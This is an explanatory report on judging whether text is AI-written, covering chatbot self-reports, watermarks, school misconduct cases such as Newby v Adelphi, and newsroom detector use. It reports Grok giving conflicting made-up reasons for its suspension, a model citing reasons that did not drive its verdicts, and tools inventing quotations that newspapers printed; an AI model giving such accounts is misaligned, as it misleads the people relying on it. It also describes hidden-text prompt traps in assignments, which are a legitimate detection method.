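In August 2025 the social network X briefly suspended the account of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Users asked Grok why, and it gave several conflicting reasons, including that X had punished it for statements about Gaza. News outlets reported these explanations. Musk then wrote that the suspension was an error and that Grok did not know why it had happened. Musk had an interest in playing the matter down, but Grok's explanations could not all have been true. A chatbot can report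 why a company suspended its account only if that information is in its context or it can look it up.

The misquotation at Ars Technica began with a similar question, when the reporter asked ChatGPT why a different AI tool had refused to process a blog post. ChatGPT had access to the post but not to the other tool's rules, so any explanation based on those rules could only be a guess.

Even when a model explains a judgement it has just made, the reasons it gives may not be the ones that mattered. About one in ten of Claude Opus 5.5's explanations for fully human texts cited a date in the text as evidence that it predated language models. Yet the dates hardly affected its verdicts. When Desai and colleagues changed every year to 2026 in 190 documents that contained dates, no more than four of the model's 190 verdicts on the prose changed, which was no more than when they reran the same prompt.

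Models have some ability to report on themselves. When a model rereads its earlier answer in the same conversation, it repeats much of the same internal calculation, so in principle it has something to report on. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by inserting a word the model had not chosen into its answer and asking whether it had meant to write it. Models often answered that they had not. They were more likely to answer that they had when the researchers also planted the matching idea in the model's earlier internal activity, so they seem to have compared the word with traces of what they had been about to write. But in a related test, even the best model detected a planted idea only about a fifth of the time. This ability is far too unreliable to support a reporter's account of why a chatbot made an error.

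### Saved conversations and watermarks

Many chatbot products save a user's past conversations, and some can search them, so a student can open an old chat and show a teacher what they asked for and what came back. Reading the saved conversation is better than asking the chatbot to describe it, since the description is also newly generated text. An empty history proves little, because people can delete chats or use another product.

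Stored information can also influence an answer without the user noticing. In an early run, Desai and colleagues saw Anthropic's coding tool quote the account owner's email address when asked who had written a text. The owner had written the text, but the answer came partly from the account, not only from the style.

The other kind of record is a watermark, a hidden pattern in the text itself. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains the method. When several next words would be equally good, such as "overcast" and "grey" in a sentence about the weather, a secret key and the few preceding words determine the choice instead of an ordinary random number. Readers don't notice the pattern, but someone with the key can check whether the word choices across a whole passage fit it.

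This differs from asking Claude whether it wrote something, because the check uses the key and does not depend on the model's opinion. It also has limits:

- It needs enough text, and works less well on factual passages, where the model has fewer free choices.
- It can show that Claude was probably involved, but not whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. A student's own essay carries the watermark throughout if Claude translated it.
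- It cannot detect another company's model.
- A missing watermark does not show that a person wrote the text, since heavy editing or paraphrasing can remove it.

Few people can run the check themselves. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, its text detector is open only to eligible organisations, including media, fact-checking and educational ones. OpenAI extended its marking to text in the EU in October 2026, according to *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*. OpenAI's *Content provenance* page says only approved organisations can check text. Anyone can use OpenAI's public checker for images, audio and PDFs, which looks for OpenAI's watermarks and signed information about a file's origin.

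### What to check instead

The best replacement for the chatbot's answer depends on what the person wanted to know:

| Question to the chatbot | Better evidence |
|---|---|
| Did you write this student's essay? | Drafts, revision history, any AI use the student disclosed, and the student's own explanation of the work |
| Did I get this passage from you? | The saved conversation |
| Is this quotation or reference real? | The original source |
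| Why did you give that answer? | Several new runs, changing one part of the prompt at a time |
| Can you search the web or remember me? | The product's settings and current documentation |

The first row follows Karr and colleagues' advice on what to review alongside a detector's score. The fourth uses the method that exposed the dates in Claude's explanations. If a user suspects that a chatbot favoured a job applicant because of a famous university, changing only the university's name will reveal more than asking the chatbot for its reasons. Each version needs several runs because answers vary by chance.

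Anyone who still wants a chatbot's opinion on whether a text is AI-written should first test the chatbot, like any untested detector, on texts of known origin, using the same model and prompt as in the real case. Karr and colleagues also warn that privacy rules may restrict uploading students' work to an outside service, so a teacher needs to check those rules first.

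## Deciding a misconduct case in a school or university

When a teacher reports a suspicion about an essay, it becomes a misconduct case, and a student can wrongly lose a grade, a clean record or a place on the course. Software now prompts many of these suspicions, since more than 40 per cent of American teachers of grades 6 to 12 used detectors in 2024–25, according to NPR's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI*. In an earlier Center for Democracy and Technology survey, reported by K-12 Dive, two thirds of teachers had received no guidance from their schools on how to respond to suspected AI misuse.

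Most cases begin with a suspicion, followed by a search for evidence, a meeting with the student, a decision and sometimes an appeal. Orion Newby's case at Adelphi University, a private university in New York State, went through all of these stages and then to court. The judge, Marber (2026), described what happened at each stage in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*.

### The first suspicion

Newby started at Adelphi in August 2024 in a programme that gives autistic students individual academic support. In November he handed in a history essay that he had worked on with one of the programme's tutors. His professor, who knew he was in the programme, gave it zero. Newsday reported that the essay seemed "too advanced" for a first-year student. Newby attributed its style to his disabilities and the tutoring.

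Teachers who think this way assume they know what a student can do, so they conclude that unexpectedly good work came from somewhere else. Sometimes they are right, but a tutor, more time or a subject the student loves can also explain it, and the teacher will find this out only by asking. At Adelphi, Newby received the zero three days before meeting the professor, and so was already contesting a mark when they talked.

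When a detector raises the suspicion, the usual mistake is to treat any score as incriminating. The Maryland student whose teacher used a detector against the district's advice received a screenshot showing a 30.76 per cent probability that she had used AI. She denied it and asked the teacher to try another detector. The teacher lowered her grade, and later said they had never seen her message. If the probability in the screenshot was accurate, she had probably written the work herself.

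Bassett and colleagues give the example of Geneva College, which investigates any paper that scores 25 per cent or more on Turnitin. They argue that relying on scores this way makes it almost certain that some innocent students will be found guilty. But a threshold for opening an investigation is defensible if the investigation can clear the student, which depends on what staff accept as evidence.

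### Gathering evidence

After a flag, staff often look for more signs of AI use, and each one they find makes them more confident. This is reasonable only if the check that found the sign could also have produced evidence against AI use, and if the sign does not depend on the same feature of the text as the flag. Bassett and colleagues reject almost every usual kind of corroboration, but their objections are stronger for some kinds than for others.

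Stylistic signs add the least to a detector's flag because the detector has already responded to the essay's style. A marker who then notices stock phrases and tidy lists is counting the same evidence twice. Bassett and colleagues add that people who look for signs of AI after a flag tend to overlook what doesn't fit, such as a personal example or a reference specific to the assignment. A marker who writes down any concerns before seeing the score gives an opinion that the score hasn't influenced, although most readers are not very accurate at judging whether AI wrote a text.

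A second detector has a similar weakness, because it may react to the same features as the first. Turnitin had scored Newby's essay at 100. His parents ran it through two other detectors, and both put the chance that AI had written it at 0 per cent. The conflict was a good reason to doubt Turnitin's score, but it could not show which product was wrong.

Some teachers give the assignment to a chatbot and compare its answer with the student's. Bassett and colleagues object that nobody has defined how much similarity is too much, and that two writers may independently choose the same structure and reach the same conclusion because the assignment shapes every answer. A teacher can check this by comparing the chatbot's answer with a few essays on the same question from before ChatGPT. If those are similar too, the student's resemblance to the chatbot isn't evidence of cheating. A shared oddity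 is much better evidence. If the same invented quotation appears in the student's essay and the chatbot's answer, coincidence is hard to believe, just as it is when two students make the same strange mistake in an exam. A chatbot answer that looks nothing like the essay doesn't clear the student, because the chatbot would write something different next time.

Comparing an essay with the student's past work can show that the writing has changed, but not why. Bassett and colleagues point out that writing changes with feedback, familiarity with the subject, stress and illness, and that a suspicious reader may mistake progress for cheating. The comparison is more useful when the student wrote the earlier pieces under supervision and the person comparing them doesn't know which piece is in doubt. Even then, it cannot distinguish a chatbot's help from that of a parent, tutor or hired writer. In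 Newby's case, a careful comparison might have correctly shown that he had help, but his programme existed to provide it.

Hidden instructions in an assignment can provide much stronger evidence. The teacher adds a line in tiny white type that asks for something irrelevant. Bassett and colleagues quote an example from Faulkner University, which suggests asking for a metaphor that links photosynthesis to a baseball team's World Series win. Students reading the page won't notice the line, but if they paste the whole page into a chatbot, the metaphor may turn up in the answer. A professor at Alcorn State University in Mississippi caught 32 students this way on a summer midterm, according to *Alcorn State University Professor Catches 32 Students Using AI Chatbots On Midterm* (Michelle, 2026).

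Bassett and colleagues call hidden-text traps deceptive and damaging to trust, and expect developers to train models to ignore them. The ethical objection doesn't weaken the evidence, since hardly anyone would link photosynthesis to baseball by chance. But because models may ignore the trap, an ordinary answer doesn't show that a student avoided using a chatbot. The trap may also catch honest students who use a screen reader, since the software may read the hidden line aloud as part of the question. Even when it catches a chatbot's answer, it shows only that the student gave the question to a chatbot. That may be enough in an exam that forbids AI, but not in coursework where students may ask a chatbot to explain the task.

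Invented references are the easiest evidence to act on. Bassett and colleagues say they suggest AI use but don't prove it, and argue that this doesn't matter because submitting fabricated references is misconduct however the student came by them. The teacher can therefore drop the claim about AI and allege only that the references are fabricated, which anyone can check and the student can rebut by producing the sources. Before making the accusation, the teacher should rule out ordinary errors such as a wrong year, a dead link or a misspelled name. The teacher should also ask whether the student copied the reference from another publication that had it wrong, since that would suggest the student cited a source without reading it, which is a different offence from inventing one.

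Drafts and revision history can make a student's own work look suspicious or AI-written work look genuine. A student may have written an essay in another program and pasted it in all at once, or produced a long typing history by copying a chatbot's answer from a second screen. The composition instructor Mills, in *A brief update*, describes a student who supplied a document history showing him typing an essay that he later admitted was AI-written. Bassett and colleagues add that AI agents can now draft and revise a document in steps, as a person would. They also consider it unfair to penalize students for lacking drafts unless students were told to keep them when the work was assigned.

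### Meeting the student

Newby's professor asked him whether he had used Grammarly, a tool that corrects grammar and can also generate text, to write the essay. According to Newby's petition to the court, he denied it. According to the professor's report, filed the same day, Newby said that AI had not produced the essay but that he had used Grammarly. Both accounts could be accurate if Newby used Grammarly only to correct his grammar.

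Misconduct decisions can go wrong when the decision-maker assumes that "Did you use AI?" has a yes-or-no answer. A high school student in Ohio, whose first language is Mandarin, told NPR that he had used Grammarly only to clean up an assignment that GPTZero then flagged. *Making AI work for students* (2026), a study by England's higher education regulator, the Office for Students, and the sector body Advance HE, found that students are often unclear about whether and how they may use AI in assessed work. It is more useful to ask which tools the student used, when and for what, with the assignment's instructions at hand.

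A teacher can also ask the student to explain the essay, for example why it uses one case and not another. This tests whether the student understands the work, which is often what the assignment was meant to measure, but it is weaker evidence about who wrote it. Someone who studied a chatbot's essay the night before may answer well, and an anxious student may answer badly about their own.

Bassett and colleagues therefore want universities to separate conversations held as part of an assessment from those held in a misconduct investigation. A teacher may ask any student to discuss their work as part of an assessment, and a student who refuses can fail it. Once an investigation begins, the student has a right to silence and the university has to prove its case. The article is less clear about what silence means. It says a student's silence cannot establish misconduct, but it also describes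 a refusal to respond, or an inability to discuss one's own work, as strong evidence that might be used against the student. The simplest solution is to announce at the start of a course that any student may have to discuss their work, and to hold some of these conversations with students nobody suspects.

A confession seems to settle a misconduct case. John Grady, a high school teacher near Cleveland, runs every essay through GPTZero. If the score is above 50 per cent, he checks the revision history to see how long the student spent writing and how many edits they made. If that also looks suspicious, he asks the student about it. He told NPR that in about 75 per cent of AI cases the student admits it, and then has to rewrite the essay for less credit.

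Bassett and colleagues reject confessions as proof that the detector was right. They compare this to believing in astrology because a horoscope came true, and warn that some students confess under pressure. The comparison is overstated, since a student who used a chatbot is more likely to confess than one who didn't, and a true confession means the flag was correct in that case. But Grady talks only to students with both a high score and a thin revision history, so his figure is weak evidence of how often GPTZero is right on its own. Pressure is the more serious problem, because an innocent student has a reason to confess if admitting guilt means a rewrite and denying it means a hearing.

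A confession is more convincing when it contains something the teacher did not already know, such as the prompt the student typed or the saved conversation. One that only repeats the accusation deserves caution, especially if the teacher offered a lighter penalty in return. British universities may need to pay more attention to this. Wonkhe's *AI policies (and related misconduct policies) across the UK* (2026) examined the misconduct procedures of all 140 universities and found that they increasingly rely on declarations, oral examinations and admissions, with fewer safeguards than students' unions might expect.

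### The decision

Adelphi's case against Newby rested on the professor's report, which cited Turnitin's score of 100 per cent and the conversation about Grammarly. On 3 December 2024 the university's academic integrity officer notified Newby that his professor had found him responsible, and that he had to attend a plagiarism workshop within 30 days or lose the ability to register for courses.

The next day the professor emailed Newby to say he had expected the integrity office to consider the file and make its own decision, but its system seemed to treat a student as responsible by default unless the student contested the claim again. He advised Newby to do so. The professor believed he had raised a concern, but the office had treated it as a verdict, and each had relied on the other to weigh the evidence. An institution can check its own files for this mistake by looking for an explanation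 of why the evidence is sufficient. If a file contains only a score, a report and a penalty, probably nobody weighed the evidence.

Instructors can go on treating a detector score as proof even when a rule forbids it. Washington State University did not allow detector results as the only support for a misconduct case. Yet Davis, its vice provost, reported that in 33 per cent of the AI cases before its hearing boards between 2023 and 2025, the board found the student not responsible because the detector result was the only evidence. In each of these cases, an instructor brought an accusation that the rules should have stopped, and a student had to go through a hearing to end it. The figure does not show how many accused students were innocent, since the boards judged the evidence and could not know who had written the work. Davis also described growing distress and anger among students over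 accusations based on false flags.

Bassett and colleagues warn that students often have to prove their innocence, even where the rules put the burden of proof on the university. They quote a policy at Brewton-Parker Christian University that makes students responsible for proving that their work is original. Few writers can prove this. Someone who wrote an essay alone in a document without saved versions may have nothing to show, and a lack of drafts is not evidence that a chatbot wrote the essay.

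The usual standard of proof is the balance of probabilities, meaning that misconduct must be more likely than not. A flag from a good detector can make it more likely than not that a model worked on the text, but whoever decides the case also has to establish what the rules allowed and what the student did.

A detector's flag can still start an inquiry that reaches a sound result. Santiago Schnell, the provost of Dartmouth College, resigned in October 2026 after a detector had flagged his writing. *Dartmouth provost resigns after AI detector flags his writing* (Williams, 2026) reports that a faculty committee had found that he used AI to alter his writing in a meaningful way and was not forthcoming about it. The finding about his candour concerned his conduct, which no detector can measure.

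### Appeals and lawsuits

Newby appealed on 5 December, arguing that he had not had a fair hearing or the help of an adviser. Two days later the integrity officer who had issued the original notice rejected the appeal, writing that a group of faculty had reviewed the professor's evidence and found it sufficient. Newby sued in July 2025.

Courts in New York give private universities wide discretion over discipline. They ask only whether a university acted arbitrarily or failed to follow its own rules in substance. Marber ruled on 28 January 2026 that Adelphi had failed on both counts, for four reasons:

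- The professor's email undermined the accusation, which left the finding without a valid basis.
- Adelphi had not given Newby the chance to consult an adviser of his choice, as its code of conduct promised.
- The officer had not considered Newby's evidence, the two detector results.
- The same officer had issued the finding and decided the appeal, which made the right to appeal meaningless.

The judge annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record.

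The judge did not decide who wrote the essay, although CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reported that the court had found that Newby did not use AI to cheat. She also did not rule that Turnitin is unreliable or that the other two detectors were right. Their scores of 0 per cent were no better as proof than Turnitin's 100 per cent, but Adelphi's code required a decision based on the relevant information, and the officer had considered only one side's. A university with the same score and a fair procedure might have won. The law firm LCW's *Court rules that university must expunge record for student* concluded that someone who took no part in the original decision should hear the appeal.

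Other students have lost their cases. In February 2026, *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* (Brown, 2026) reported that a court had upheld the University of Minnesota's expulsion of a student for alleged AI use in an exam. Faculty members had said that the answers showed signs of AI, and the court found substantial evidence for the university's decision. Neither this ruling nor the one in Newby's case proves whether the student used AI.

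Students can also win appeals inside the university. In October, Wallace (2026) reported in *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments* that a senior at the University of Houston-Downtown had successfully appealed an F received after being accused of submitting AI-generated work. A successful appeal is a clear warning that the first decision was weak, so it is worth recording the reasons for each one and checking whether the same kind of evidence has decided other cases.

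A lawsuit against the University of Michigan may test how disability law applies to accusations of AI use. The university put a student on disciplinary probation for using AI to write course papers and required her to write a 1,000-word reflective essay. She says that traits related to her anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorders could make her writing look AI-generated. She sued in February 2026, claiming violations of two disability laws and her constitutional right to due process. On 28 July a federal judge refused to let her proceed under a pseudonym, as the law professor Eugene Volokh reported in Reason. That ruling did not address whether the university had treated her unfairly, and her claims were still undecided.

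The refusal affects other students too, because anyone who goes to court to remove an accusation from a private record may have to be publicly named in connection with it. Court is also slow, and the ruling in Newby's case came 14 months after the accusation. His penalty began as a workshop, but his parents had learned that a second alleged offence could mean expulsion.

### The instructors' side

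The published cases mostly concern students who say they were wrongly accused. Students whose AI-written work earns a good mark don't appeal, so there are few records of undetected AI use. Between June and September 2026 the Office for Students and Advance HE spoke to more than 300 students and staff, mainly at English institutions. The two organisations concluded that students can frequently use AI to complete unsupervised assessments to a high standard, without showing the knowledge the assessments are supposed to test. According to the passages Goldbach quotes, this can take only minutes. The study also found that detectors do not identify AI use consistently, and that a university usually can't establish for certain whether a student followed its AI policy.

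This research consists of conversations and does not measure how many students cheat. *Making AI work for students* (Fleming and Harrison-Graves, 2026) cites a survey finding that 94 per cent of students use generative AI when completing assessed work, but that figure doesn't measure cheating either, because it includes permitted uses such as asking for an explanation. In these conversations, some students felt pressure to use AI because it seemed the most reliable route to a good grade, and many were frustrated that their universities could not tell human work from AI work.

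When Washington State cancelled Turnitin's detector in the middle of a semester, partly because of an estimate of 1,485 false flags, some faculty members protested in *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*, a post on the Faculty Senate's forum. They pointed out that the university already prohibited cases based on a detector alone, so the cancellation also stopped instructors from using a flag in a permitted way, as a reason to compare an essay with earlier work or look for firmer evidence. They asked how the university had measured students' distress. They also objected that it was buying AI products and encouraging their use while giving instructors little help with misuse, particularly in online courses that depend on writing. The Senate agreed that faculty should have had more notice and needed more tools.

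The reply also stated that faculty generally don't rely on a detector alone. That is compatible with Davis's figure of 33 per cent, because hearing boards see only the cases that instructors report. Most instructors may use detectors carefully while a few make many of the weak accusations.

Mills opposed AI detectors for two years before starting to use one in online writing courses. The student with the typed document history changed Mills's mind. That student admitted using AI only when he realised that he would get no credit and that the college would run his writing through a detector if he appealed. Mills now tells students that the software makes mistakes, and gives the benefit of the doubt to anyone who can discuss the essay, shows how they wrote it and denies using AI. A student who cannot discuss the work has to rewrite it.

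In autumn 2025 Turnitin flagged many more of Mills's students, and Mills often ended up apologising to them. Mills had no way to be sure those flags were wrong, but the policy limited the harm from either kind of mistake. In an anonymous survey at the end of the semester, no student opposed detection, though Mills acknowledges that some may not have trusted the anonymity.

### Banning detectors, talking to students or changing the assessment

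Many universities have stopped relying on AI detectors. Davis listed six large American research universities that had banned them from misconduct cases, and AFP's *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (2026) describes a wider move away from them in the United States, even as chatbots make cheating easier. Of the nine South African universities that described their policies to Mashabane for *SA universities move beyond AI detection tools* (2026), some had stopped using detectors and one had never used them.

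A ban prevents accusations based on a score and keeps students' work off outside companies' servers. It also spares honest students from changing their writing to avoid being flagged. The Maryland student now runs every assignment through several detectors and rewrites the sentences they flag, which adds about half an hour each time. But a ban does not stop teachers from suspecting students. They may rely on their own judgment, which is usually worse than a good detector at spotting AI writing, or privately use a free website, as her teacher apparently did with a tool the district had not bought. A school that bans detectors therefore still needs rules for handling suspicions that arise from a teacher's own reading.

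Using a flag to open a conversation, as Mills and Grady do, catches some AI use that a ban would miss. Broward County's public schools in Florida, which are paying Turnitin more than $550,000 over three years, say they use flags for the same purpose. This approach works best when the conversation can end without a penalty and the teacher has time for it. Grady's students lose credit if they confess, so their conversations are part of a misconduct process and need similar safeguards. Bassett and colleagues also argue that detectors mostly catch students who are bad at hiding AI use. Conversations don't solve that problem, because teachers hold them only with flagged students.

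Of the three options, only changing the assessment also deals with undetected use. The University of Bath uses a "two-lane" model, in which students either work in a closed, AI-free setting or do an assignment that staff have designed on the assumption that they will use AI. Davis recommended a similar approach from the University of Sydney. According to Times Higher Education's *OfS pushes in-person exams to ‘protect sector’s reputation’* (2026), the English regulator favours assessments that prevent AI use in many cases. The regulator's study lists presentations and practical work as possibilities alongside exams.

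The disadvantages are cost and fairness. A closed exam can't test whether someone can work on a question for six weeks, and students who write with assistive software or a tutor may not be able to show what they know in two hours. In *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector for AI*, McVitty (2026) agrees with the regulator's conclusions but notes that universities are trying to redesign their teaching with little money and no roadmap. McVitty thinks advice on how to do this would help them more than being told what to achieve.

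A university can supervise only the assessments that determine whether a student passes and let ordinary essays count for less, so that a flagged essay leads to a conversation and rarely to a hearing. Supervision is harder in online courses. Mills points out that these courses let many working-class students and parents attend college, and some of them may be unable to come to campus for an exam. A short video discussion of each essay is one substitute, but at 15 minutes a student, a class of 40 takes ten hours per assignment.

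## Deciding what to publish in a newsroom

An editor who suspects a writer of using AI may have only an afternoon to decide and can reject the article without giving a reason, whereas a university that suspects a student has a written procedure and usually an appeal. Journalists also judge other people's writing in public, and many use chatbots to research their own. Their beliefs about AI therefore affect whether they accept an article, accuse another writer or trust a chatbot's facts.

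### Accepting or rejecting suspected copy

During 2026 many editors and reporters settled on one detector, Pangram. Columbia Journalism Review's *Pangram dreams of a slop-free future* reports that the newsletter platform Substack is working with Pangram to let readers scan posts for AI text, and that NewsGuard, which rates news outlets, also has a deal with Pangram. Book publishers use it to vet manuscripts, according to The Week's *Pangram* (2026). *Textual sleuths fight AI slop with Pangram* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that people credit it with exposing AI use at *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*.

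Editors have good reason to want help screening submissions. The science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* received about 1,100 submissions a month in 2021 and twice as many by February 2023, when its editor, Neil Clarke, temporarily stopped taking them. In NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026), Clarke says he doesn't screen manuscripts with detectors, but that some could help overwhelmed editors who check the results.

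The same report describes Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, who sent a writing sample to a prospective client. The client replied that several detectors had flagged it. McGraw says she wrote all of it herself. The client confirmed to NPR that she had screened the sample, but said she hired someone else because of experience and fit. She paid McGraw for the samples. The check, the flags and the lost job are therefore established, but it isn't known whether the flags were wrong, and the two women disagree about whether they influenced the hiring decision.

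McGraw has since stopped using em dashes and certain words, and she sometimes leaves out commas to make her writing look human. This probably protects her less than she hopes. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told NPR that detectors weigh patterns across a whole piece, so a single word or dash doesn't determine the result.

Clarke's rule is that "submissions should end in rejection, not an accusation". A wrongly rejected writer loses a fee, but one who is also accused can lose other editors' trust. However, a writer who isn't told the reason can't dispute it, so the editor never learns of the mistake.

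Some of the worst recent failures had more to do with the writer's identity than with the prose. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), Press Gazette's running list of such incidents, describes an article in *Science* by someone impersonating the freelance journalist Caroline Williams. The editors had dealt with the impostor only by email and discovered the deception three months after publication. Two of the quotations came from other writers' stories.

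The Canadian magazine *Policy Options* published work by "Daniel Robson", an apparently invented expert, partly because other outlets already had. Its editor called this a trust cascade, in which being published becomes a credential. A video call with the writer and a call to one of the sources can often confirm that the writer exists and that an interview took place, which an AI-detector score cannot do.

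### What the rules forbid and what a flag shows

Suppose the writer is real, the facts hold up and the detector still flags the article. What the editor should do then depends on the outlet's rules, which vary widely. In May 2026 the *New York Times* banned contributors from drafting or editing with generative AI, even to tidy or reword their own sentences. The *Wall Street Journal* has published no such rules for contributors. Its opinion editor, Paul Gigot, says the question is whether a piece reflects the author's original argument. Four cases from 2026 in Tobitt's list show how differently outlets treat AI assistance:

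| Writer and outlet | Reported use of AI | Outlet's response |
|---|---|---|
| Ricardo Hausmann, *Financial Times* | Condensing a longer draft | Added a note saying this broke its code |
| Stanley Druckenmiller, *Wall Street Journal* | Writing the piece, with some suggestions rejected | Defended publication |
| Jo Tarnawsky, *Crikey* | Proofreading, subheadings and some rephrasing | Removed the articles |
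| Cath Ellis, *Sydney Morning Herald* | Drafting from 40,000 words of her own material | Removed the article |

Pangram rated Hausmann's article 79 per cent AI and Druckenmiller's 100 per cent. An editor could not have learned from either figure how each man produced his article. The programmer Ronacher (2026) points out in *Interpreting Pangram* that a writer who uses a chatbot as an assistant may well get a score of 100 per cent on a post that doesn't feel AI-written.

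How much this matters depends on the outlet's rule. The *New York Times* forbids both drafting and editing with AI, so a correct flag on a contributor's own words would point to a breach either way. At an outlet that allows AI editing but not AI drafting, the same flag isn't enough to establish a breach. Under Gigot's test, the flag is barely relevant because it doesn't show whose argument the article makes.

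Flagged text may not be the writer's own. Pangram can flag a quotation that a press officer produced with a chatbot and a reporter copied in good faith. The writer may also not know the publication's rules. *Crikey* admitted that it had not sent Tarnawsky its guidelines before she submitted her article.

### How much AI text newspapers print

The best evidence on undisclosed AI use in newspapers comes from *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025). The team collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025, and ran each one through the AI detector Pangram. It labelled 5.2 per cent as AI-generated and 3.9 per cent as mixed, meaning that only some segments looked human.

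The share was 9.3 per cent at papers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7 per cent at larger ones. Weather reports had the highest AI scores of any topic. At the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, Pangram flagged 4.5 per cent of opinion pieces but only 0.7 per cent of news articles, and most of the flagged opinion writers were occasional contributors.

To study disclosure, the researchers read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper. Only seven told readers about AI use, and 186 of the newspapers had no public policy on AI. The researchers also checked the facts in 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human. They found at least one invented claim, such as a fabricated quotation or a wrong statistic, in 41 of the articles labelled AI-generated and 5 of those labelled human. This doesn't prove that AI caused all the extra errors,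 because a short-staffed paper may both use AI more and check less.

All of these findings rely on Pangram to identify AI-written articles, and two of the paper's authors founded the company. When the researchers ran Pangram on 5,029 opinion articles from before December 2022, it flagged 5, a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. They also ran GPTZero on 1,000 articles. GPTZero's labels matched 98.4 per cent of Pangram's human labels but only 78.4 per cent of Pangram's AI labels, probably because the two products treat mixed text differently.

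At a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, about 170 of the roughly 17,000 flags on news articles would be wrong, so the overall figure of 9 per cent hardly changes. The rate matters more for the opinion pieces, which go back to 2022, when almost nobody used AI. Pangram flagged about 430 of the 44,803 pieces, and the same rate would produce about 45 wrong flags, or one in ten. In 2025, when it flagged 3.4 per cent, about one flag in 34 would be wrong. These error rates are low enough to measure a trend, but naming every flagged writer would probably defame some of them. The researchers tell readers not to treat any result as an accusation.

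### Accusing a writer in print

On 25 November 2026 the *New York Times* published an essay by Jonathan Alpert, a psychotherapist, arguing against cutting off relatives over politics. Readers posted screenshots in which the AI detector Pangram rated over 70 per cent of it as AI-generated. Dupré (2026) got the same result for her Futurism story, *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?* She also tested several of Alpert's other articles from 2026, and Pangram rated over 90 per cent of their text as AI-generated. It rated his articles from the 2010s as entirely human-written.

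Alpert denies using AI to write any of them. When Dupré asked whether he had used it to generate or edit any of the published text, he answered, "I wrote the article myself." He added that he had occasionally accepted automatic spelling and grammar suggestions. The *New York Times* did not respond to her.

The scores, the newspaper's ban and Alpert's denial are all documented. It is not known whether a model worked on the essay or, if one did, what it contributed. The number of people who posted the same screenshot doesn't strengthen the evidence, because running the same software on the same text again adds nothing new.

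The older articles are more informative because they make it unlikely that Alpert has always written in a way that triggers Pangram. But they are at least several years old, and he says his style has changed and that many editors have shaped it. The best evidence is probably in the newspaper's files. Alpert says the essay went through several rounds of revision with the editors, so they should have the version he submitted and a record of what changed.

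Supporters of public exposure argue that readers are entitled to know who wrote what they read. Whitcomb (2026), in *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud*, doesn't object to AI writing but considers presenting it as one's own work a form of fraud. Exposure has also brought out the truth in some cases. Druckenmiller, for example, confirmed his AI use only after readers had speculated about it publicly. Few newspapers disclose AI use voluntarily, so outsiders may be the only people who will ask about it.

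Whitcomb also answers the claim that detectors are biased against African writers, who often learn a careful, formal English. He cites a test by the blogger Cremieux in which Pangram flagged none of 150 articles that the *Pan African Review* had published before 2024, but flagged many later ones. This is good evidence that the magazine's usual style did not trigger Pangram, though the false positive rate could still be as high as about 2 per cent. Whitcomb acknowledges that Pangram may have trained on the old articles as examples of human writing, which would weaken the evidence.

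The case against exposing a writer for suspected AI use is that someone who wrote every word may have no way to prove it. The Authors Guild told writers in May that detectors create "an environment reminiscent of witch hunts", according to NPR. In October Pangram flagged almost all of the story that had just won Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza the Caine Prize for African Writing. He says the story is entirely his own work, but anyone who searches for his name will now find the dispute as well as the prize. The essayist deBoer's accuser had tested only part of his essay, so he could at least publish the conflicting result for the whole.

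Wrong flags may be more of a concern than Pangram's published false positive rate of about one in 24,000 suggests, because the figure comes from the company and readers don't choose articles to test at random. They are more likely to scan an essay they dislike, and they post the flags and forget the clean results. Alpert suspects that some of his critics had political motives. Such motives wouldn't make the score wrong, but they would affect which writers have to defend themselves.

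The argument for exposing a writer's use of AI is strongest when the evidence goes beyond an AI detector's score. In January 2026 the *New York Times* ran a book review that shared language with an earlier one in *The Guardian*. A reader noticed the overlap, which anyone could check by comparing the two reviews, and the reviewer admitted that an AI tool had introduced it. Other outlets have published text that still contained a chatbot's remarks to its user, which is almost as conclusive.

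When an AI detector's score is the only evidence, publishing it next to a denial favors the accusation, because many readers take the score as a finding and the denial as what a guilty person would say. Phrasing the headline as a question doesn't solve this. An editor can still report on undisclosed AI use without naming an individual, or ask the outlet that published the article to investigate.

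### Relying on a chatbot for facts

Reporters who would never publish a detector score as fact may still take a quotation from a chatbot. Many people think of a chatbot as a search engine. A search engine returns documents, and the user can usually see when it hasn't found the right one, but a chatbot may write a fluent answer whether or not it has the right information.

In May 2026, a journalist at the Danish newspaper *Berlingske* used an AI tool to summarise expert quotations from an earlier article, but the article was missing from the tool's input. The tool produced quotations and sources anyway, and the newspaper printed them. It later removed seven paragraphs and suspended the journalist.

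The *New York Times* made a subtler mistake. It attributed to Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservatives, a remark he had never made. An AI tool had summarised his views and presented the summary as a quotation. The false quotation included the word "turncoats", which he did not use in the real speech quoted in the corrected article. The correction took more than two weeks. The summary may have been a fair account of his position, which is partly why nobody noticed the mistake.

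*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test of chatbots on news. On each of 14 days in February 2026, the researchers collected that day's stories from six regional BBC services, in six languages, and had Gemini 3 Flash write multiple-choice questions about specific details in them. They put the 2,100 questions to six chatbots with web search on. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6 per cent correctly, Grok 4 95.0 per cent, GPT-5 85.0 per cent and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash may have had a slight advantage because it wrote the questions.

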